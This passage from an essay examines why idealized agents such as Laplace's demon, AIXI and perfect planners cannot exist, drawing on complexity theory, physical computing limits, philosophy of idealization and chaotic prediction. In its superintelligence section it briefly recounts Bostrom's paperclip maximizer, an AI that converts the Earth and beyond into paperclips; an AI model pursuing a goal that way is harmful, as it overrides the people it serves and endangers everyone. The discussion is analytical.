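# Computational Limits and Impossible Ideal Agents: From Laplace's Demon to Superintelligence

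## What makes an imagined agent impossible

An ideal agent is an imagined reasoner that performs some mental task perfectly, however much time, memory or information it takes. The most famous is probably the intellect that Pierre-Simon Laplace described in 1814, which knows every force and position in nature at one moment and so foresees everything that happens afterwards. Economists write about consumers who always pick the best option open to them, and logicians about thinkers who believe everything that follows from what they believe. In the theory of artificial intelligence, Marcus Hutter's formal agent AIXI considers every environment that a program could simulate, gives simpler ones more weight, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. Ideal agents also appear in arguments about superintelligence, meaning an AI system that far exceeds people, or organizations of people,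 across most cognitive tasks. Superintelligent agents need not be ideal ones, though the two are easy to confuse.

Arguments that an ideal agent cannot exist rest on four different grounds: contradiction, uncomputability, a need for more resources than are physically available, and computational hardness that follows from an unproved conjecture. The ground affects how well a bounded version of the agent can do the same task with finite time, memory and information. The bounded version may come very close to the ideal or hardly approach it at all.

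### Four grounds of impossibility

Some imagined agents are impossible because their descriptions contradict themselves. For example, an agent that truthfully answers every yes-or-no question would have to answer "Will you answer no to this question?" Answering yes would be false because the agent did not answer no, and answering no would be false because it did. More speed or memory would not help, since nothing could fit the description. An agent that truthfully answers questions about everything except its own answers involves no contradiction.

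Other tasks are consistent but uncomputable. Each question has a right answer, yet no program that always halts gives all the right answers. The standard example is the task of telling, for every program, whether it will ever halt, which Alan Turing proved no program can do. A being that could do it involves no contradiction, so ruling it out of the physical world requires the further premise that no physical process can compute what programs cannot.

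A task can also be computable but require a computer too large to fit in the known universe. *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity*, by Larry Stockmeyer and Albert Meyer (2002), presents a proof from Stockmeyer's 1974 thesis about a small language for statements about whole numbers and finite sets of them. Any circuit that correctly separates the true statements of up to 610 symbols from the rest must have more than 10^125 gates, the basic switches of a computer. Even if each gate were the size of a proton, that many would not fit in the known universe.

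For many practical tasks, nobody has such a proof. For example, no one knows a fast method that always finds a courier's shortest round trip through a list of towns. Most specialists believe that none exists, but that belief rests on the conjecture that P ≠ NP. If the conjecture is false, such a method exists, and an agent that needs it would not be impossible for this reason.

### Programs, instances and growth

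A program is a finite list of exact instructions that a machine can follow without judgement. In computer science, a problem is a family of questions of the same form, such as "what is the product of these two numbers?", and an instance is one of those questions, such as 12 × 7. The size of an instance, usually written n, is roughly the number of symbols needed to write it down.

Whether a task is feasible depends mostly on how the number of steps grows with the size of the input, n. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2011) compares multiplication with factoring. Multiplying two n-digit numbers by the school method takes about n² steps. Splitting an n-digit number into its prime factors takes about 2 to the power of the cube root of n steps by the fastest method he cites. Most internet cryptography relied on that gap when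 he wrote.

Growth is polynomial if the work stays below some fixed power of n, the input length in symbols, and exponential if the work multiplies by a constant factor with each added symbol. As n goes from 10 to 100, n² rises from 100 to 10,000, while 2^n rises from 1,024 to about 10^30. When the work doubles with each added symbol, a computer a thousand times as fast can handle inputs only about ten symbols longer in the same time.

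Computer scientists therefore call a problem tractable if some program solves it in polynomial time. The convention has exceptions. Aaronson notes that a program that needs 1.00000001^n steps would be faster than one that needs n^10000 on any instance people will ever encounter. He defends the convention because polynomial programs have usually turned out fast in practice and exponential ones slow, and because nearly any change in how one builds the machine or encodes the question leaves the same problems tractable.

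### The complexity classes and what is proved about them

Theorists sort yes-or-no problems into classes by the resources that suffice for them. Five classes are enough for the ideal agents considered here.

| Class | Which problems belong to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Some program decides them in polynomial time | Is this number prime? |
| NP | Every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time | Is there a round trip through these towns of at most 900 km? |
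| PSPACE | Some program decides them with polynomial memory, however long it runs | Can the first player force a win in a game with a modest limit on its length? |
| EXPTIME | Some program decides them in exponential time | Does this program stop within k steps, where k may have as many digits as the program has symbols? |
| NEXP | Every "yes" has a certificate, possibly exponentially long, that a program can check in exponential time | Is there a round trip within the limit, when a short formula describes a map with exponentially many towns? |

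Each class contains the ones above it. A program with polynomial memory can solve an NP problem by trying the certificates one after another and reusing the same space, so NP lies inside PSPACE. Such a program has at most exponentially many distinct states, and if it returns to one it will loop forever. A program that stops must therefore stop within exponential time, so PSPACE lies inside EXPTIME.

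EXPTIME contains P, and the time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965, proves that it is strictly larger. Let D be a program that reads the text of any program M, n symbols long, runs M on that same text for 2^n steps, and then answers no if M answered yes, and yes otherwise. D needs only exponential time. Suppose a polynomial-time program Q always agrees with D. We can pad Q's text with idle comments until Q can read it and finish within 2^n steps, which must happen at some length because 2^n outgrows every polynomial. Given that padded text, D runs Q to the end and returns the opposite answer, so Q does not always agree with D. The trick question about answering no uses the same reversal, but here it proves a theorem about running time.

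A parallel theorem separates NP from NEXP. Nearly everything in between is open. Since P differs from EXPTIME, at least one of the steps from P to NP, from NP to PSPACE and from PSPACE to EXPTIME must be a real increase, but nobody has proved which. There is no proof that P differs from NP, or even from PSPACE. In 2011 Aaronson ranked a proof that P differs from PSPACE as almost as great a prize as a proof that P differs from NP.

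Whether P ≠ NP was still an open question in late November 2026. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence that it is true at 96 percent. He had lowered it from 97 to 95 when OpenAI and Anthropic announced a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture, then raised it by a point when both companies released proofs of an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. According to The Standard's *Shock, vindication, regret*, the researchers who proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis were helping to organize an independent review. Aaronson's estimate is one expert's judgement, but it suggests that P ≠ NP is likely enough to plan on, though less certain than a theorem.

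Four days later, Basu and Sabin (2026) reported in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* on fears that an AI solution to P versus NP would put everything from bank transactions to nuclear secrets at risk. A proof that P = NP would break most present-day encryption if it came with a method fast enough to use, but a proof that P ≠ NP would not weaken any cipher.

### What a hardness result leaves open

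A hardness result is conditional if it depends on an unproved conjecture, such as P ≠ NP, and unconditional if it is proved without one. The hardness of the courier's problem is conditional. The time hierarchy theorem and the bound of more than 10^125 gates are unconditional, so no future algorithm will overturn them.

Nearly all of these results, conditional or not, concern the worst case. They give a lower bound on the time any exact method needs on the hardest instances, but not on typical ones. Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) describes a case that shows how wide the gap between the two can be. In March 2003 Keld Helsgaun found a round trip of 855,597 units through 24,978 places in Sweden. By June other computations had shown that no tour could be more than 69 units shorter, a margin of less than 0.01%. In May 2004, after the equivalent of about 85 years of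 work by a single computer, researchers completed the proof that no shorter tour existed. The number of possible tours has about 99,000 digits. The researchers found arguments that eliminated enormous numbers of tours together instead of checking them one by one, which solved this instance without making the general problem any easier.

*10 quick takes about AGI*, an essay from the online discussion of AI risk, is right that worst-case results have no practical bearing on what an AI can do, because a particular instance may have a regularity to exploit, an approximation may be good enough, and an AI can sometimes avoid the problem altogether. But the essay goes too far in concluding the same about all of complexity theory, since cryptographers rely on the assumption that instances drawn at random are hard. That assumption may be stronger than P ≠ NP. The existence of pseudorandom generators,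 which turn a short random seed into a long string that no efficient program can tell from true randomness, would imply P ≠ NP, but nobody has shown the converse.

Another weakness of worst-case bounds is that a theorem showing that the work grows at least like c^n may matter only for very large n, if c is barely above 1. Stockmeyer and Meyer wanted a bound for instances that fit on a page. They could not use running time alone, because a machine can answer any finite set of questions by looking them up in a built-in table. So they measured the machine's size by counting the gates in its circuit. Each of the 63 symbols in their language takes six binary digits, so a sentence of 610 symbols takes 3,660 inputs. The bound holds for every possible circuit with those inputs, including one that is just an enormous lookup table. Allowing for error hardly helps, since a circuit that uses random choices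 and is right with probability of at least two thirds still needs 10^125 gates for sentences of 614 symbols. Many individual sentences of that length are easy, but no device that handles all of them can exist.

### A budget for the universe

Showing that an agent would need more computation than physics allows requires a figure for the physical limit. The physicist Seth Lloyd derived one from known physics in *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002). Under the Margolus–Levitin theorem of quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E above its lowest state can pass through at most 2E/πħ fully distinct states per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. Lloyd counts each such change as one operation, such as flipping a nuclear spin that stores a bit. Splitting the energy among processors slows each one in proportion, so running them in parallel does not raise the total number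 of operations per second.

If the universe has age t and matter density ρ, the matter within the distance ct that light has travelled has an energy of about ρc² × c³t³. Dividing this energy by ħ gives the operations per second, and multiplying by t gives the total, ρc⁵t⁴/ħ. A density of 10^-27 kilograms per cubic metre and an age of 10^10 years give about 10^120 operations, on about 10^90 bits held in matter and radiation. Lloyd's deliberately high estimate for all the computers people had built by then is about 10^31 operations.

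Suppose a planner faces 400 yes-or-no choices, such as which of 400 projects to fund, and proposes to examine every combination. There are 2^400 combinations, about 2.6 × 10^120. Even if examining each one took a single operation, and it would take far more, the search would need more operations than the observable universe can have performed since the Big Bang.

Lloyd's figure is accurate only to an order of magnitude or so and covers only the past, but neither limitation makes the planner possible. The total grows with the square of the universe's age, so a universe ten times as old could have performed a hundred times as many operations, enough for six or seven more choices. A quantum computer raises the limit from about 400 choices to about 800, because Grover's algorithm searches 2^N possibilities in about 2^(N/2) steps. Aaronson notes that this is the best quantum mechanics allows for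 a search space without any known structure.

All of this is an argument only against trying every combination. If the projects don't affect one another and money is no constraint, the planner can judge each one separately and finish after 400 checks. A huge number of combinations proves an agent impossible only together with a theorem that no shortcut exists. Stockmeyer and Meyer proved such a theorem for their language, but nobody has proved one for the courier's problem.

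### Five features of the imagined superintelligence

Pebblebed's *"Intelligence" is not a technical term. Hardness is* (2025) complains that arguments about superintelligence usually start by assuming the machine has godlike computing powers. Five such powers are worth testing: flawless prediction, knowledge of every consequence, optimal learning, optimal planning and perfect goal pursuit. All five have some basis in the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the two writers who did most to shape the debate, but seldom as literal claims. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defines superintelligence relative to humans, as an intellect that greatly exceeds their performance in virtually all domains of interest.

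In Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008), a superintelligence named Omega fills boxes according to its prediction of what people will choose. Omega has been right on all hundred occasions observed so far. Yudkowsky stipulates this record to set up a puzzle about rational choice and does not claim that an AI will match it.

An agent that learns optimally must also know everything its hypotheses imply, since otherwise it could not tell how well they fit the evidence. Bostrom describes a perfect Bayesian agent, which updates its probabilities optimally as evidence arrives, but says that no physical computer could run it. He uses it as a standard for judging real systems, which have to take shortcuts. Yudkowsky comes closer to a literal claim in *That Alien Message* (2008), where a Bayesian superintelligence watching webcam video of a falling apple is considering general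 relativity as a hypothesis by the third frame. *10 quick takes about AGI* expects AI to become very powerful but leaves open whether a few frames would be enough.

Bostrom lists strategizing among the "superpowers" of a superintelligence, meaning that it would greatly excel at planning. Yudkowsky's notion of instrumental efficiency, from an entry on Arbital, is more exact and also relative. An agent is efficient compared with you if its strategy is at least as good as any you can see, though a better one may exist that neither of you can find.

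Bostrom's paperclip maximizer has become a symbol of perfect goal pursuit. It is an AI that is told to make as many paperclips as possible and converts the Earth, then more and more of the observable universe, into paperclips. Bostrom uses it to illustrate how a harmless-sounding goal could end in catastrophe. The AI must keep to its goal and be far more capable than its opponents, but the outcome would be the same if it made mistakes and corrected enough of them.

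## Benign and impossible idealizations in scientific models

An argument about a machine that predicts or plans perfectly can be correct even though no such machine can exist. Physicists calculate with frictionless planes and biologists with infinitely large populations, and both get useful results. These are idealizations, deliberately false assumptions in a model. Mäki's *Puzzled by idealizations and understanding their functions* (2019) lists infinite populations along with the ideal gas, the "economic man" of textbooks and the perfectly just society, all of which conflict with known facts. An idealization is harmless if the conclusion would still hold under a more accurate assumption, and misleading otherwise.

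Scientists idealize because a full description is often too complicated to calculate with, or because it hides the cause they want to study. A biologist can assume an infinitely large population, where chance has no effect on how common a gene becomes, to work out the effect of natural selection alone. The same assumption would mislead someone studying a herd of twenty animals, where a gene can vanish because its few carriers happen to die young.

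A false assumption can be a small error for one purpose and a large one for another. *Idealisations in Economics*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, borrows an example from the economist Milton Friedman, in which air has little effect on how fast a baseball falls from a low height but greatly slows a feather. Similarly, a simple explanation of a gas's pressure in a closed container can ignore collisions between molecules, but those collisions greatly affect how fast the gas spreads from an open one.

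### Galilean idealization and how to check it

In 1985 the philosopher Ernan McMullin coined the term "Galilean idealization" for simplifications that make a problem solvable and that later work can gradually remove. Galileo, for example, ignored air resistance to find the law of falling bodies. Philosophers call removing such simplifications de-idealization. If the result changes little as the complications are added back, it did not depend on leaving them out.

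*De-Idealizing De-Idealization* (Luo and Chua, 2026) re-examines McMullin's main example, Niels Bohr's 1913 model of the hydrogen atom. In Bohr's model, an electron orbits a nucleus that never moves, obeys Newton's mechanics and gives off no radiation while it stays in its orbit. A real nucleus moves slightly, but it is about 1,836 times as heavy as the electron, so allowing for its motion changes the predicted energies by only about 0.05 percent. Arnold Sommerfeld then replaced Newton's mechanics with relativity. His version predicted fine splittings in the hydrogen spectrum that Bohr's missed. It reduces to Bohr's model when the electron is slow compared with light, so Bohr's main results did not depend on ignoring relativity.

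Some of Bohr's assumptions cannot be treated this way. Quantum mechanics, which replaced his model, has no definite orbits. The philosopher Alisa Bokulich argues that the orbits are a fiction that no correction can make true, but that they still help to explain the atom's behaviour.

Tarja Knuuttila and Mary Morgan raise a broader objection in *Deidealization* (2019). Scientists usually start with a simple model rather than simplifying a complete description of the world, so there is no complete description to return to. Angela Potochnik adds that scientists often have no interest in removing their idealizations.

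Luo and Chua reply that a check requires only a somewhat more realistic model, not a complete one. Sommerfeld still treated the proton as having no internal structure, but his model could show how much relativity mattered. Measurements can also provide a check. The Rydberg constant fixes the wavelengths of hydrogen's spectral lines, and Bohr's model gave a value for it close to the one experimenters had already found. The reply is convincing, but anyone who reasons from an ideal agent still needs at least one less perfect agent to compare it with, or some observations of real ones.

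### Idealizations that scientists keep

Michael Weisberg's *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007) distinguishes Galilean idealization from minimalist idealization. Galilean idealization is temporary in principle, since better mathematics or faster computers should make the simplification unnecessary. Minimalist idealization permanently leaves out everything except the causes that make a difference to the phenomenon. The explanation of gas pressure that ignores collisions between molecules is minimalist, because including them would lengthen the calculation without improving the explanation.

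Weisberg's remaining kind, multiple-models idealization, uses several models whose assumptions contradict one another. Weather forecasters do this when no single model is best for every purpose. The false assumptions are tolerable because they differ from model to model, so a result that appears in all the models is unlikely to come from any one false assumption.

*Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* describes a common defence of minimalist models, which is that correcting their false assumptions would hardly change their predictions. Wayne, in *Expanding the Scope of Explanatory Idealization*, argues that idealizations can explain even when they are not harmless in this way. Even if Wayne is right, a model that helps to explain one feature of a system may be an unreliable guide to the rest, so each conclusion drawn from it needs its own check.

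### Norton's distinction between approximation and idealization

Checking an idealization is harder when it assumes something infinite, such as unlimited time or memory. The natural method is to study larger and larger finite systems and see what limit they approach. Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, shows that this method can fail. He calls an inexact description of a system an "approximation". He reserves "idealization" for a second system, real or imaginary, some of whose properties inexactly describe the first.

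Take a stone of unit mass that falls from rest through thin air. If g is the acceleration due to gravity and k measures the air's resistance, its speed after time t is

v = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + …

When k is small, v = gt describes the early part of the fall well. With k = 0.01 per second, the speed it gives is about 1 percent too high after two seconds. The formula approximately describes the stone in air, and it exactly describes an imaginary stone falling in a vacuum. That imaginary stone is an idealization in Norton's sense, and moving between the approximation and the idealization causes no problems here.

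The same move fails for a colony of bacteria. Biologists often describe its growth by n(t) = n(0)e^(kt), although the formula almost never gives a whole number and a colony always contains a whole number of bacteria. The relative error shrinks as the colony grows, so the formula is an excellent approximation for large colonies. But it does not exactly describe an infinite colony, because putting an infinite number into it gives only "infinity = infinity", with no information about growth.

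Norton distinguishes between a limit property of such a series, which is the value that some property of the systems approaches, and its limit system, which is the object that the systems themselves approach, if there is one. He illustrates how the two are related with the ratio of surface area to volume in three growing shapes.

A capsule is a cylinder with a half-sphere on each end. If its radius is 1 and the cylindrical part has length a, its surface area is 2πa + 4π and its volume is πa + 4π/3. The ratio of surface area to volume is 2 + 4/(3a + 4), which approaches 2 as a increases. The capsule approaches an infinitely long cylinder. Each unit of that cylinder's length has a surface area of 2π and a volume of π, so its ratio is also 2, the same as the limit of the capsules' ratios.

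A sphere of radius r has surface area 4πr² and volume 4πr³/3, so its ratio of surface area to volume is 3/r, which approaches 0 as the sphere grows. No limit system has this limit property, because the surface of an infinite sphere would consist of points infinitely far from its centre, and space contains no such points.

An ellipsoid shows how the limit of a ratio can differ from the ratio in the limit system. If a sphere of radius 1 is stretched in one direction until each tip is a distance a from the centre, its volume is 4πa/3. For large a, its surface area is close to π²a, so the ratio of surface area to volume approaches 3π/4, or about 2.356. As a grows, the sides near the centre become closer to parallel, and the limit system is again the infinite cylinder, with a ratio of 2. The ratios differ because every finite ellipsoid tapers, to a radius of about 0.87 halfway from the centre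 to the tip however long it is, while the infinite cylinder does not taper.

| Shape | Ratio at size 10 | Ratio at size 100 | Limit property | Limit system and its ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capsule (size = a) | 2.118 | 2.013 | 2 | Infinite cylinder, 2 |
| Sphere (size = r) | 0.3 | 0.03 | 0 | None |
| Ellipsoid (size = a) | 2.367 | 2.356 | 3π/4 ≈ 2.356 | Infinite cylinder, 2 |

Using the infinite cylinder to estimate the ratio of a very long ellipsoid gives an answer about 15 percent too low, and stretching the ellipsoid further would not remove the error. The limit property, 3π/4, is accurate to within half a percent at a = 10.

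### The dispute over infinite systems in physics

Physicists face the same problem when they explain phase transitions, such as the boiling of water. Statistical mechanics derives the properties of matter from a sum over all the states its molecules can be in. For a finite number of molecules, this sum changes smoothly with temperature, so the properties derived from it cannot jump. A jump appears only in the limit of infinitely many molecules. The physicist Leo Kadanoff concluded that phase transitions require an infinite system, although real water has a finite number of molecules.

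The philosopher Robert Batterman takes this to show that some infinite idealizations are indispensable. He also argues from universality, which means that very different substances behave alike near their critical points. Near the critical temperature, many quantities vary as a power of the distance from it, and the powers are the same for many fluids and magnets. Batterman holds that physicists explain this similarity by taking an infinite limit in which the differences between the substances cease to matter, and that a more detailed finite description would not explain it.

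Norton answers that the explanation uses limit properties and does not need an infinite system. In his example, a particle of type n has the potential energy (x/L)^(2n) at a distance x from the centre, for some fixed length L. The curve is smooth for every finite n, but at n = 1,000 it rises from about two billionths at x = 0.99L to more than 400 million at x = 1.01L. For most purposes that is a vertical wall, and it does not require an infinite n. Jeremy Butterfield calls this "emergence before the limit".

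Norton similarly argues that calculations with the renormalization group, the method behind the results on universality, have to follow finite systems and treat the infinite case only as their limit. The method repeatedly merges neighbouring particles into clusters, and each merger must leave the total energy and other thermodynamic quantities unchanged. In an infinite system the sum over states is zero or infinite, so this requirement would yield nothing useful.

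Systems that are actually infinite can also behave in ways that no finite one does. Norton describes an endless row of equal masses joined by springs, all at rest. The equations allow the whole row to start moving without any cause, because each mass is set moving by the next one along and there is no last mass. A finite row stays still because its last mass has nothing beyond it to set it moving. The infinite row violates determinism and the conservation of energy, which hold in every finite row. Physicists can add conditions that exclude such behaviour, but they choose them by looking at how finite systems behave.

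Norton has the better argument about the jumps. If water changed discontinuously when it boiled, that would be evidence against the theory that it consists of finitely many molecules. Luo and Chua also judge that recent work has largely answered Batterman's worry. Batterman may still be right that the limit makes it easier to see which details are irrelevant. That would justify calculating the limit, but not believing that an infinite system has the properties of a real one.

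### Three questions for an ideal agent

An ideal agent is often a limit of this sort, in which a reasoner's time or memory grows until it is unlimited. Norton's distinction raises the questions of whether such a limit system exists and whether its properties match the limits of the real systems' properties. It also matters whether the real systems approach the limit fast enough for the limit to be relevant to them.

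An agent that truthfully answers every yes-or-no question cannot exist because its description, like that of the infinite sphere, contradicts itself. Real agents could still answer an ever larger share of the questions on a list. The claim that this share can approach 100 percent may be true and useful, provided nobody then reasons about an agent that answers them all.

In one case from economics, the limit system exists but has the wrong properties. If many shops sell the same product and shoppers can compare prices at no cost, competition pushes the price down to what the product costs to supply. In 1971 the economist Peter Diamond showed that this result can reverse if each visit to another shop costs a shopper even a penny. A shop can then charge slightly more than its rivals, because its customers would spend more on going elsewhere than they would save. Every shop has the same incentive,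 so the price climbs to the level a monopolist would choose. In Diamond's model this happens however small the cost of a visit is, as long as it is above zero, so even shoppers who are almost perfectly informed pay the monopoly price.

A limit that exists and has the right properties may still be too far away to be useful. Imagine a planner whose choices fall short of the best possible by 1/t after t hours of thought. It comes within 10 percent of the best after 10 hours and within 1 percent after 100. A second planner, whose shortfall is 1/log₂ t, needs 1,024 hours to come within 10 percent and 2^100 hours, about 10^16 times the present age of the universe, to come within 1 percent. Both planners have the same limit, but the ideal is a good guide to what a somewhat better planner could do only in the first case.

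An idealized agent can model some properties of real agents well and others badly. Norton remarks that a clay brick is a good model of a wooden block for studying how blocks stack, but a bad one for studying whether they float. Similarly, AIXI might be a fair model of how evidence favours one hypothesis over another but a poor model of how long learning takes.

### Can an unattainable ideal be a standard?

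Philosophers also use ideal agents to describe how people ought to reason. On the standard Bayesian view, people should have credences, or degrees of belief, that obey the laws of probability exactly, and should be certain of every logical truth. No one meets this standard, so its purpose is not obvious.

Mark Colyvan argued in 2013 that many supposed norms of rationality are idealizations that simplify theorists' work, like the assumption that fluids cannot be compressed. If so, a person who is unsure of a difficult theorem departs from the idealization, as real water does when it compresses slightly, but need not be defective. Theorists should also justify these norms as modellers do, by showing that the false assumptions do no harm in the case at hand.

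Jennifer Carr defends the study of ideal reasoners by separating two kinds of evaluation. We can ask what someone with no cognitive limits would believe, or what a human being could reasonably believe, and both questions are legitimate. For example, an ideal reasoner would be certain of a digit of π that nobody has calculated, because it follows from the definition of π. A person without a computer can sensibly assign a credence of 1/10 to each of the ten possible digits, though this falls short of the ideal.

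Copying the ideal reasoner's certainty would be a mistake, however, because someone who picked a digit and felt sure of it would be wrong about nine times in ten. *The End of Decision Theory* argues more generally that much of what ideal deciders do makes sense only because they differ from us. It says that decision theory aims to explain real behaviour by describing these imaginary deciders, and that people should not try to become more like them.

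Julia Staffel (2019), in *Unsettled Thoughts*, gives the most detailed case for approximating the ideal. She argues that less irrational credences are generally more accurate and better at guiding action, and that distance measures can make this precise. *Settling the Unsettled*, a discussion of her book, contrasts this with competing for a dream job, where the second-best candidate gets nothing. Staffel thinks that coming closer to ideal rationality does bring more of its benefit.

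Suppose someone has a credence of 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and also 0.6 that it will not. They should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for one worth a dollar if it doesn't. They would spend $1.20 on the pair and get back $1 whether or not it rains. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Lowering both credences to 0.55 halves the loss, and lowering them to 0.5 removes it.

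Accuracy improves at the same time. A common way to measure inaccuracy is to square the gap between each credence and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false) and add up the results. Whether or not it rains, the total falls from 0.52 to 0.505 and then to 0.5. The person therefore benefits from each step towards the ideal, even without reaching it.

Other ways of becoming coherent are less helpful. If the person changes their credences to 0.05 for rain and 0.95 for no rain, they become more rational in one respect, because their credences now obey the laws of probability and the Dutch book disappears. But if it rains, their inaccuracy rises from 0.52 to about 1.8.

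Economists know a general form of this problem as the theory of the second best, which Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956. When one condition for the best outcome cannot be met, meeting the others may make things worse, because flaws can compensate for each other. For example, someone who wrongly believes that an old ladder is safe is better off if they also keep forgetting to clear the gutters, since forgetting keeps them off the ladder.

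Staffel's defence therefore works best where a measure tracks the benefits and the whole set of credences moves toward the ideal. It doesn't guarantee that an agent will do better by improving one ability at a time, because the agent could get closer to the ideal in most respects and still act worse than before.

One way to get better advice is to put some of the real agent's limits back into the standard. Weirich (2018), in *Change in the Decision Sciences*, describes progress in normative models of choice as the removal of idealizations, much as McMullin described progress in physics. Suppose a chess player has thirty legal moves and ten minutes left on the clock. By a standard that ignores thinking time, the player should examine every move, but spending a minute on each would lose the game on time. Once the standard includes the time limit, the player should study the few moves that look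 promising.

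## Laplace's demon and the limits of predicting a chaotic world

The intellect now usually called Laplace's demon appears near the start of *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (1814), which Laplace developed from a lecture of 1795. He assumed that every state of the universe is the effect of the one before it. He concluded that "nothing would be uncertain" for an intelligence that knew the universe's complete state at one instant and could analyse that much data, because it could work out the whole past and future.

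Laplace used this intelligence to explain what probability is. He did not expect anyone to build or become it, and he thought the human mind would always remain "infinitely removed" from it. On his view, the path of a single molecule of air is as fixed as the orbit of a planet, and people speak of chance only because they don't know the causes. Probability measures what they know and don't know, so his account doesn't depend on whether a machine could ever do what the demon does.

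Laplace's evidence came from astronomy. Edmond Halley recognized that the comets of 1531, 1607 and 1682 were the same object and predicted that it would return around the end of 1758. Alexis Clairaut then calculated how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb its path and put its closest approach to the Sun near the beginning of April 1759. The comet reached that point in mid-March, about three weeks earlier than he had forecast, a small error for a calculation done by hand. Laplace inferred that the regularity seen in the comet's motion holds everywhere.

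*Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) distinguishes three powers the demon needs: exact knowledge of the state of the world at one moment, exact knowledge of the laws by which that state changes, and unlimited power to calculate. If the laws involve chance, as most physicists take quantum mechanics to imply, even a demon with all three could predict only the exact probabilities of future events. Prediction can also fail in a deterministic world, and how it fails depends on which power is missing.

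### How small errors grow

Halley's comet was a favourable case for prediction because a small error in its observed position causes only a small error in its predicted return. In a chaotic system, two almost identical starting states soon lead to very different outcomes. Mathematicians call this sensitive dependence on initial conditions, and its popular name is the butterfly effect.

Suppose a forecaster's data contain a small error ε. In a chaotic system the error grows on average by a constant factor in each unit of time, so after time t it is about

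error(t) = ε e^(λt)

The growth rate λ is the system's Lyapunov exponent, and it is positive if the system is chaotic. If the forecast is useful only while the error stays below some tolerance δ, we can set ε e^(λt) equal to δ and solve for t. The result is the prediction horizon, a standard formula that Ganguly (2025), in *Dual Computational Horizons*, states with an additional constant:

T = (1/λ) ln(δ/ε)

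Because the forecast horizon grows only logarithmically with the accuracy of the initial data, better measurements extend it surprisingly little. If errors double every day and a forecast stays useful until its error has grown a thousandfold, the horizon is about ten days. Instruments a thousand times as accurate would extend it to about twenty days, and reaching thirty would require another thousandfold improvement. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) argues, in reply to Laplace, that even if exact data would allow exact predictions, predictions from approximate data stay approximately correct only for a short time.

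Heninger (2023) analysed a simplified game of pinball for the research group AI Impacts. A ball moves without friction between three round posts of radius R = 2 cm, with gaps of L = 5 cm between them. If the line of the ball's approach passes at a distance b from a post's centre, the ball strikes the surface at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ, and its direction changes by 2θ.

Suppose the real path lies a tiny distance db to one side of the predicted one. The angle θ is then wrong by dθ = db/(R cos θ), and the two paths leave the post at an angle of 2dθ to each other. After crossing the gap, they are at least 2L dθ apart. Since cos θ is at most 1, that distance is at least (2L/R) db, which is 5 db.

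The error therefore grows at least fivefold with every bounce. If it starts at 10^-10 metres, about the width of an atom, it reaches 5^12 × 10^-10 metres, or 2.4 cm, after 12 bounces. That is more than the radius of a post, so a ball that should have hit the next post in the centre might miss it. Here λ is ln 5 per bounce, and halving the initial error extends the horizon by ln 2/ln 5, or about 0.43 bounces.

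Heninger's conclusion that no intelligence could predict more than 12 bounces is too strict. He argues that Heisenberg's uncertainty principle rules out placing the ball more precisely than the width of an atom. But the principle limits how precisely position and momentum can both be fixed, and for an object as heavy as an 80-gram ball, that limit is far below the size of an atom. If the ball travels at one metre per second, the smallest possible error at the first post is roughly 10^-17 metres, which grows to the size of a post after about 22 bounces. This still supports his main point, since ten million times the precision allows only ten more bounces.

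More computing power would not help. To predict 1,000 bounces, a player would have to know the starting position to about 700 decimal places. An ordinary computer can easily do arithmetic with numbers that long, but no instrument could measure a position that precisely.

### Undecidable motion

In 1990 the physicist Cristopher Moore showed that some simple deterministic systems have long-run behaviour that no program can predict, even when their starting state is known exactly. He did this by making a moving particle carry out a computation.

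A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, reads and writes symbols on a tape one square at a time. The digits of one of the particle's coordinates can store the symbols to the left of the current square, and the digits of another can store the symbols to the right. When the machine moves one square, one set of digits shifts up a place and the other shifts down, which amounts to multiplying one coordinate by ten and dividing the other by ten. Moore showed that a particle moving under suitable forces in three dimensions can perform these steps, and that it enters a certain region if and only if the machine halts. A program that could always tell whether the particle will enter that region would therefore solve the halting problem, which no program can solve.

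Fluids can behave the same way. In 2021 Robert Cardona, Eva Miranda, Daniel Peralta-Salas and Francisco Presas constructed a steady flow of an ideal fluid, one without viscosity, in which the path of a drifting particle simulates a universal computer. Their flow exists in a specially curved three-dimensional space, so it does not model water in a tank.

These theorems concern questions about all future time. A program can still calculate where the particle will be at noon tomorrow by simulating its motion until then. But Laplace's demon sees the entire future, so it would have to know whether the particle ever arrives. A faster computer would not help, because simulating a particle that never arrives takes infinitely many steps.

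The theorems also require unlimited precision, because the digits of the particle's coordinates have to store an entire tape. Mark Braverman, Alexander Grigo and Cristóbal Rojas showed in 2012 that a small amount of random noise destroys a system's ability to compute this way and makes its long-run statistics computable. Real systems always have some noise, so in practice chaos is probably a more serious obstacle to prediction than uncomputability. Ganguly argues that no algorithmic agent can compute its own prediction horizon for every chaotic environment, but only sketches a proof. Forecasters can still estimate their horizon from how fast their past errors grew.

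### When the laws are slightly wrong

Frigg and colleagues argue that a small error in the laws can be worse than a small error in the data. They imagine that the demon has two apprentices with unlimited computing power but imprecise data. The Senior Apprentice knows the exact laws, while the Freshman Apprentice has laws that are slightly wrong.

The Senior can deal with her problem by using probabilities. She takes a distribution over all the starting states that fit her data and calculates how each would evolve under the true laws. Her forecasts become vaguer with time, but they remain as informative as her data allow. The Freshman copies her method and hopes that nearly correct laws will give nearly correct probabilities.

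The demon tests them on the fish in a pond. Let r be the number of fish as a fraction of the most the pond can hold. The Freshman thinks that next week's value will be 4r(1 − r). The true value is

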